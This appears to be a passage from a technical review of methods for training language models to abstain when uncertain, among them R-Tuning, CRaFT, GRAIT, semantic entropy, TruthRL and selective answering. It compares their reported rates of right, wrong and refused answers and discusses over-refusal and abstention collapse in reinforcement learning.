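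On MMLU, CRaFT scores a higher THS than the baseline by giving 12.0 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, though it also gives 10.6 fewer right ones. It refuses 37% of the questions, compared with 14.5% for the baseline, which is an odd result for a method meant to reduce over-refusal. Across two models and four tests, CRaFT has the higher THS in all eight comparisons but fewer right answers in seven.

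The ranking depends heavily on the penalty for a wrong answer. That penalty is the starting model's ratio of right to wrong answers, regardless of how much harm an error does to a user. On MMLU the ratio is 66.8/33.1, so a wrong answer cancels about two right ones. On Natural Questions it is 0.68, so a wrong answer cancels less than one right answer. Permitting refusal in the prompt scores best on Natural Questions, but CRaFT would overtake it if each wrong answer cancelled more than about 1.1 right ones.

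Refusal labels also do not account for all the right answers lost on Natural Questions. When both models were allowed to refuse, the untuned model got 31.1% right, while a model tuned on TriviaQA with no "I don't know" examples got 21.0% right. Much of the loss seems to come from the fine-tuning itself.

### Choosing examples by their gradients

Several of the same researchers later developed another selection method, *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which uses gradients. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would shift the model's weights. GRAIT picks the "I don't know" examples whose gradients best match the average for all the unknown questions, since these should teach refusal most efficiently. During training, it gives less weight to examples that would also push known questions towards refusal.

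After GRAIT training, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answered 50.4% of MMLU questions correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, for a THS of 36.4. GRAIT's weighting step, which is meant to reduce over-refusal, added only 0.9 points to the THS. The choice of which known questions to keep mattered far more. GRAIT keeps those the model answers most reliably, and choosing them at random instead lowered the THS to 20.0, about the same as with correctness-based labels. On Natural Questions, GRAIT scored −4.4, again below the prompt's 5.0.

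The experiments also suggest why over-refusal is hard to remove. The examples that best taught the model to refuse unknown questions also tended to make it more likely to refuse known ones, with a correlation of 0.886. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated.

Comparing the GRAIT and CRaFT papers shows how much "R-Tuning" results depend on the training set-up. GRAIT's R-Tuning baseline got 25.1% of Natural Questions right and 74.9% wrong, so it refused nothing. The equivalent baseline in the CRaFT paper refused 57%. The CRaFT experiments updated all the model's weights for this task, whereas GRAIT's used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

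In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that the choice of examples matters. They rewrote 2.5% of the responses in a tuning set as abstentions. Across four models, rewriting the examples estimated to influence abstention most had a larger effect than rewriting random ones. However, their test questions were unanswerable for everyone, not just for a particular model.

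### Labels based on repeated answers

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, tried to improve the labels by sampling ten answers to each question. They compared three ways of using the samples. The simplest trained the model to refuse a question only if all ten answers were wrong. The second added a statement of confidence, such as "I'm about 90% confident", to the answers it kept. The third put all ten samples into the training set and replaced each wrong one with a refusal, so a question with nine right answers supplied nine answers and one refusal.

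On TriviaQA, the simplest method led LLaMA2-Chat-13B to refuse 48% of the questions it could not answer and 10% of those it had previously answered correctly. Using all ten samples raised these figures to 68% and 16%. Having the model express its confidence in words was a good compromise. It gave 59% and 11%, and overall accuracy was almost unchanged.

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a much stricter rule to build its "Idk" (I don't know) dataset. A question counted as known only if all ten of the model's answers were right, so a question it answered correctly nine times out of ten was still labeled with a refusal. Supervised training on this dataset made Llama-2-7b-chat too cautious, partly because it was trained to refuse questions it could usually answer.

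Preference training reduced over-refusal. It shows the model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For a question the model can answer, the better response is the correct answer and the worse one is "I don't know". This trains the model against refusing such questions, whereas supervised training shows refusals only as responses to imitate.

### Grouping answers by meaning

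Semantic entropy corrects a weakness of R-Tuning's entropy version, which counts different wordings of the same answer as disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" and then "Paris is France's capital". If those are the only two samples, ordinary entropy is 0.69, as though the model were split between two answers. Semantic entropy is 0 because both sentences mean the same thing.

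Semantic entropy uses a second language model to check whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, and puts them in the same group if they do. The formula is the same as in the entropy version, except that it uses each group's share of the samples instead of each distinct wording's share.

Tjandra and colleagues sampled ten answers per question. They trained the model to say "I don't know the answer" when the semantic entropy of those answers exceeded a threshold, and to repeat its usual answer otherwise. Like the entropy version of R-Tuning, the method needs no answer key but misses errors that the model makes consistently.

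They evaluated the models with accuracy-engagement distance (AED), which measures how far a model is from answering everything correctly. For D questions, C right answers and I wrong ones,

AED = √[(I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)]

A lower AED is better. A model that answers all 2,500 questions and gets 70% right has an AED of 0.30. A model that answers only ten and gets seven right has the same accuracy on the questions it answers, but its AED is 0.71.

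The table gives the average AED for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, with answers grouped by the stronger of the two models used for this. "R-Tuning" here means the replacement version, trained on the model's own correct answers.

| Test | Untuned | R-Tuning | Entropy version | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence answers, familiar datasets | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| Short answers, familiar datasets | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.428 |
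| Sentence answers, unfamiliar datasets | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, unfamiliar datasets | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.473 |

R-Tuning did worse than the untuned model in three of the four settings, though one of those gaps was negligible. The entropy version did badly on sentence-length answers, where wording varies most, but beat R-Tuning on short ones. Semantic entropy did best in every setting.

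The comparison favors the two entropy methods somewhat, because the researchers tried nine thresholds for each and kept the best, while R-Tuning had no threshold to adjust. They also chose those thresholds on the same familiar questions they used for the final scores. They trained on only 2,000 examples per dataset with a small LoRA set-up, which they suspect limited the performance of all the methods.

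AED and THS can rank models differently. On the MMLU results above, AED is 0.297 for correctness-based labels, 0.332 for the starting model and 0.337 for CRaFT. The method with by far the highest THS comes last on AED because AED penalizes its lost right answers more heavily. A claim that a new method "beats R-Tuning" therefore means little without the shares of right, wrong and refused answers.

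### When the prompt includes documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and put them in the prompt, so a model can answer questions that what it learned in training does not cover. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the replacement version of R-Tuning in this setting. They measured over-refusal as the share of questions Qwen-2.5-7B refused, out of those it could usually answer without documents.

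| Documents in the prompt | Over-refusal: untuned | Over-refusal: R-Tuning | Overall accuracy: untuned | Overall accuracy: R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.5% | 42.7% | 45.7% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 67.8% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 6.6% | 86.3% | 83.0% |

Overall accuracy counts both right answers and proper refusals. R-Tuning raised it when the documents were useless or absent, even though over-refusal increased, and lowered it slightly when one document contained the answer. The researchers suggest that the tuned models tend to refuse questions they cannot answer from memory, even when the prompt supplies the missing fact.

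Training the model with irrelevant documents in the prompt, while still asking it to answer the questions it knew, reduced over-refusal in the ten-irrelevant-documents test to 27.0% and raised overall accuracy to 62.0%. But this model did worse than R-Tuning when a relevant document was present, with 17.1% over-refusal and 78.7% overall accuracy.

### Does training on unknown answers do harm?

The padding version trains the model on correct answers that the starting model did not produce. Several studies suggest that such training can damage what a model already knows.

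Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). For each fact, they used ten different prompts and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples per prompt. They counted the fact as unknown if the model never produced it. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping the set's size fixed.

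The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown examples did almost no harm if training stopped when performance on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, but they did a great deal of harm after 50 passes. A model trained only on unknown facts got 95.6% of the best-known test questions right at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

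In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy peaked at 93% within the first one or two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

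The forgetting appears to come from interference between similar facts. After learning that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new facts used random identifiers instead of plausible names, the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. This is evidence against the idea that a general habit of guessing causes the forgetting, since that habit should develop whatever the names look like. But it doesn't refute R-Tuning's diagnosis, which concerns questions the model could not answer in the first place.

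According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses it saw for unknown training examples. If that applies to R-Tuning, the replacement version should refuse unfamiliar questions and the padding version should answer them with a specific guess followed by "I am unsure", which is roughly what each version is designed to do.

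*Alignment for Honesty* comes closer to testing the choice between the two. Yang and colleagues used the same 8,000 questions to train one model to refuse unknown questions and another to answer them correctly. On 1,000 separate questions that the starting model had answered correctly, the first model got 95.9% right and the second 87.7%. The starting model probably could not answer about a quarter of the training questions.

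None of these experiments tests the padding version directly, because the models that learned unknown answers did so without R-Tuning's certainty words. Adding "I am unsure" after an answer does not cancel the training on that answer, so the same interference could occur. But R-Tuning makes only one pass through the data, and both Gekhman and Kaplan found that most of the damage came later, so the risk in the original recipe is probably small. It would grow with longer training. A direct test would train the padding version with and without the unknown answers, then compare the two models on questions that the starting model already answered correctly.

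## How R-Tuning compares with reinforcement learning and with filtering answers afterwards

R-Tuning changes the examples a model imitates, whereas reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to say "I don't know" therefore depends largely on how that response is scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual scoring rewards guessing. They compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and a blank is worth 0, so the student should always guess.

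They then imagine two similar models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never states a falsehood, while Model B guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B scores higher on most benchmarks, so developers who optimize for those benchmarks end up with models like B. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention, since adding a few hallucination tests would not change the incentive. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) repeats the argument.

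This diagnosis is broader than R-Tuning's, which attributes the errors to the answers in the tuning set. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors begin in pre-training, because a model cannot infer arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from patterns. They expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear exactly once in its training text. In their account, many of these errors survive later training because of how answers are scored. If they are right, training a model for accuracy alone after R-Tuning would probably undo much of R-Tuning's effect.

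### TruthRL: a reward that separates abstentions from errors

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, changed the scoring. Their method, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a response +1 if it is correct, 0 if it abstains and −1 if it is wrong. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

from answering. This is positive only when p is above 0.5. At 60% confidence an answer is worth 0.2 on average, and at 40% it is worth −0.2, less than the 0 for abstaining. If abstention earned a reward r instead of 0, the break-even confidence would be (1 + r)/2, so a reward of 0.5 would make answering worthwhile only above 75%.

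TruthRL uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. Each response's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. A reward that only distinguishes right answers from everything else gives both −1, so neither is above average and the group has no effect on training. TruthRL gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the group instead contains one abstention and one right answer, the rewards are 0 and +1, and training discourages the abstention. An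 abstention is above average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones. A group with one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention would therefore encourage abstention, although Wei and colleagues describe every group with a right answer as discouraging it.

The comparison uses the model's current responses, so it avoids the outdated labels that cause some of R-Tuning's over-refusal. Wei and colleagues also tried adding fixed labels for questions that the starting model could not answer. With retrieved documents in the prompt, this lowered the average score, measured as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, from 25.6 to 23.2 points.

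They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives averages over the four tests, as percentages of all questions, for models working without retrieved documents. The last column is risk, the share of answered questions that the models got wrong, calculated from these averages.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
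|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary tuning | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary tuning | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 | 79 |
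| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 41 |

As Kalai and colleagues would predict, the right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention, even though the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

With Llama, R-Tuning and TruthRL answered about the same share of questions (53% and 52%), so their results can be compared directly. TruthRL gave 11 more right answers and 13 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. With Qwen, R-Tuning gave slightly fewer wrong answers, but only because it answered fewer questions. TruthRL answered about 50% more, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong.

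The R-Tuning in these experiments is a lenient form of the replacement version. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and assigned "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong, so a question that the model got right even once kept its answer. The original method checks a single answer and would almost certainly have put such a question in the uncertain set. This model therefore got more training in guessing than it would have under the original method.

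Supervised training on bare answers also damaged the model's ability to reason. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untuned Llama got 83.0% right when it reasoned step by step. Ordinary tuning on data without refusals cut this to 16.3%. R-Tuning refused 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, while TruthRL got 84.6% right. Some of TruthRL's lead therefore comes from preserving the model's ability to reason, and that part of the lead is little evidence of how well either method decides when to abstain.

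### Comparing methods at the same coverage

A developer can also filter a model's answers without retraining it. In selective answering, the model answers every question, a separate program estimates the confidence of each answer, and the system withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with R-Tuning, TruthRL and a third training method, UCPO.

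The usual scores are a poor basis for comparing R-Tuning with reinforcement learning or with filtering answers afterwards. For example, one model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only 4.95%, against 72%. Neither figure shows which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

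Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same coverage. For example, their R-Tuning model based on Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.5% of Natural Questions and got 41.1% of those wrong. When they kept the same number of answers from the original Qwen model, choosing the most confident ones, 34.5% were wrong.

This experiment tests the padding version of R-Tuning and counts every "I am unsure" as an abstention. It covers nine settings, with each of three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) tested on each of three question sets (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). None of the prompts included documents.

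One filter used semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. The other used a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden state at the end of its response to predict whether the answer is right. The researchers trained the probe on answers already marked right or wrong. They applied both filters to the starting model and to a copy trained by reinforcement learning for accuracy alone, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues criticize this kind of scoring, but here the filter removes the guesses afterwards.

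Each row below gives the average risk, in percent, over the nine settings. Every filter is set to the same coverage as the method in the first column.

| Trained method | Average coverage | Its own risk | Starting model, semantic entropy | Starting model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (padding) | 42.7 | 28.98 | 23.61 | 24.77 | 22.83 | 20.86 |
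| TruthRL | 55.8 | 26.93 | 31.29 | 31.46 | 27.39 | 26.04 |
| UCPO | 41.4 | 31.96 | 24.63 | 26.14 | 25.53 | 22.55 |

Filtering the untrained model's answers with semantic entropy beat R-Tuning in all nine settings, although by only 0.3 points in one. R-Tuning also had a higher average risk than TruthRL while answering fewer questions.

TruthRL was harder to beat, with a clearly lower risk than either filter on the starting model. Accuracy training followed by the probe had a lower risk than TruthRL, but by less than a point. Across three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards, that combination won 17 of 27 comparisons, with an average lead of 1.5 points. The lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, and on the other two models TruthRL's average risk was 0.3 points lower.

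To find out where TruthRL's advantage over simple filtering came from, Zhang, Wang and colleagues split risk into parts:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis

Here c is coverage and r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers every question. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, as a share of the questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong, which measures how well a method chooses what to withhold.

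The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, gets about 39.8 out of 100 TriviaQA questions wrong. At a coverage of 72.7%, a method withholds 27.3 answers. With semantic entropy, 86.8% of the withheld answers (23.7) were wrong, which leaves 16.1 errors among the 72.7 answers given, a risk of 22.1%. The selection was almost as accurate with TruthRL, as the starting model had got 86.2% of the questions TruthRL withheld (23.5) wrong. But TruthRL's training had also corrected a net 4.5 answers, which left 11.8 errors and a risk of 16.2%.

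Averaged over all nine settings, G_dis was 84.6% for semantic entropy and 84.3% for TruthRL, while TruthRL's G_ans was 5.1%. TruthRL's advantage over a good filter therefore came almost entirely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. Filtering by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens gave a G_dis of only 59.5%, so a comparison with that filter alone would have suggested that TruthRL was much better at deciding when to abstain.

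Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not report this breakdown for R-Tuning, so its high risk could come from worse answers, worse selection or both. Worse answers are plausible because R-Tuning trained the model on only the correct answer and the certainty words, whereas the starting model was prompted to reason first. Training also made four passes through the data instead of the original single pass, and in earlier experiments, repeated training on unknown facts made models forget known ones.

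The scoring also slightly favored the starting models, because it covered only questions on which every method produced a valid output. Most of the invalid outputs came from the starting models, and a user would experience them as failures.

### A filter or a trained habit

The main practical argument for a filter is that a developer can change its threshold without retraining the model. A medical service and a trivia game could therefore run the same model at different levels of caution. The developer can also replace the confidence estimator when a better one appears.

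However, the estimator is an extra component, and good ones take extra work. In these experiments, semantic entropy required generating ten additional responses per question and comparing their meanings. A probe adds almost no computation at use, but someone has to collect marked answers to fit it, and it needs access to the model's hidden states. It may also need refitting after each round of training. Accuracy training often made Llama's own confidence signals less informative, while the probe remained more informative because the researchers fitted a new one to the trained model.

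A model trained to abstain, whether with TruthRL or the replacement version of R-Tuning, does not need an estimator when it is used, but its level of caution is fixed. A filter can make it more cautious but not less, because the model gives no answer to the questions it refuses. On Qwen3-8B, adding a probe to TruthRL sometimes worked better at low coverage than adding one to accuracy training.

The padding version of R-Tuning could also serve as an adjustable filter, keeping only answers whose probability of "sure" is above a chosen cutoff. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not try this. They took the model's "sure" or "unsure" as final, which gave R-Tuning a single coverage level in each setting. Their results show that this default cutoff performed poorly against a filter, but not how the padding version would do at other cutoffs, or whether its probability of "sure" would be a better confidence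 estimate than semantic entropy.

### When abstention rewards collapse

In principle, a developer could also control coverage in reinforcement learning by changing the reward for abstaining. This worked fairly well for Wei and colleagues when the prompt included documents. On CRAG, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 led Llama-3.1-8B to abstain on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining had much less effect on coverage when models had no documents. In eight of their nine settings, the same three rewards changed coverage by less than 5 points. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with abstention rewards close to the penalty for a wrong answer. When the two were equal, at −1, the model answered almost everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further changed it little. By the break-even formula, a reward of −0.9 should make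 a model abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%.

The way GRPO scales rewards helps explain the jump. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a small gap between rewards can produce the same advantages as a large one. In a group with one abstention at −0.9 and one wrong answer at −1, the average is −0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, the same as if abstention earned 0.

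*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "abstention trap" in reinforcement learning. Early in training, the groups of responses that mix abstentions with answers mostly contain no right answers, so they push the model towards abstaining before it has learned to answer better. With a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

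KARL bases the reward for abstaining on the group of sampled answers. Abstaining receives +1 if none of them is right, and otherwise the same penalty as a wrong answer. A first training stage uses a plain accuracy reward on half the data, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain.

On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B got 42.7% of questions right and 16.7% wrong with KARL. The figures were 34.9% and 11.5% with TruthRL's reward, and 24.8% and 18.4% with a replacement-style version of R-Tuning. KARL and TruthRL's reward both clearly beat R-Tuning here. But KARL got more right than TruthRL's reward partly because it answered more questions, and a slightly higher share of its answers were wrong (28% against 25%). R-Tuning also transferred badly to ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, where the tuned model refused 88% of the questions although the untuned model got 82%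 right.

Collapse can make a model refuse questions it knows how to answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, trained a 1.5B model on a mix of questions so hard that answering all of them would lose points on average. The model had to use its first token to choose between answering and refusing. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer those questions, it still got 94–97% right.

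Che and colleagues explain the collapse by noting that the model uses the same weights for easy and hard questions, so training it to refuse hard questions makes it refuse easy ones too. Once the model almost never answers, it gets almost no reward signal that could teach it to answer again. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model fades at the same time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model did not collapse. A 7B model collapsed just as quickly but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. They built the training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and they suggest that TruthRL's data may not have met those conditions.

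Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report a confidence, then applying a threshold only when the model is used. This resembles a padding version of R-Tuning with an adjustable cutoff. The important difference is that they score the model's confidence against whether its own answer was right, while R-Tuning trains the model to say "I am unsure" after a correct answer that someone else supplied.

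Search agents, which query a search engine several times before answering, can show the same all-or-nothing behavior. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a 7B agent a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent refused 1.7% of questions when abstaining earned no reward and 99.9% when it earned 0.05. A second agent, which had first imitated 5,000 worked examples of searching, changed more gradually, refusing between 24% and 44% of questions as the reward rose from 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers got a better balance from this second agent by setting the reward for each question according to how often the model could already answer it. The share of its answers that were right rose from 56% to 66%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%.

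### R-Tuning followed by reinforcement learning

R-Tuning could in principle give reinforcement learning a better starting point, since a model that never abstains produces no abstentions to reward. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried this with Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model. They trained it first with the replacement version of R-Tuning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded abstaining. As a control, they trained another copy with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of questions.

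On difficult mathematics problems, the model trained with random labels did better, getting 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 21% right and 34% wrong after R-Tuning. On multiple-choice medical questions, R-Tuning led to more right answers than random labels (47% against 39%) but also more wrong ones (45% against 40%), and its results were almost the same as with reinforcement learning alone. The tests used only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

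Jha and colleagues think the first stage hurt performance by teaching the model to refuse too often. After R-Tuning, the model abstained about 60% of the time, twice as often as after random labeling, and reinforcement learning did not fix the problem. They suggest limiting "I don't know" to 20–30% of the supervised examples. Random labels also worked well on mathematics, which suggests that the first stage helped mainly by getting the model to abstain at all. Without that stage, the model almost never said "I don't know" to these problems, and reinforcement learning alone left its abstention rate at zero.
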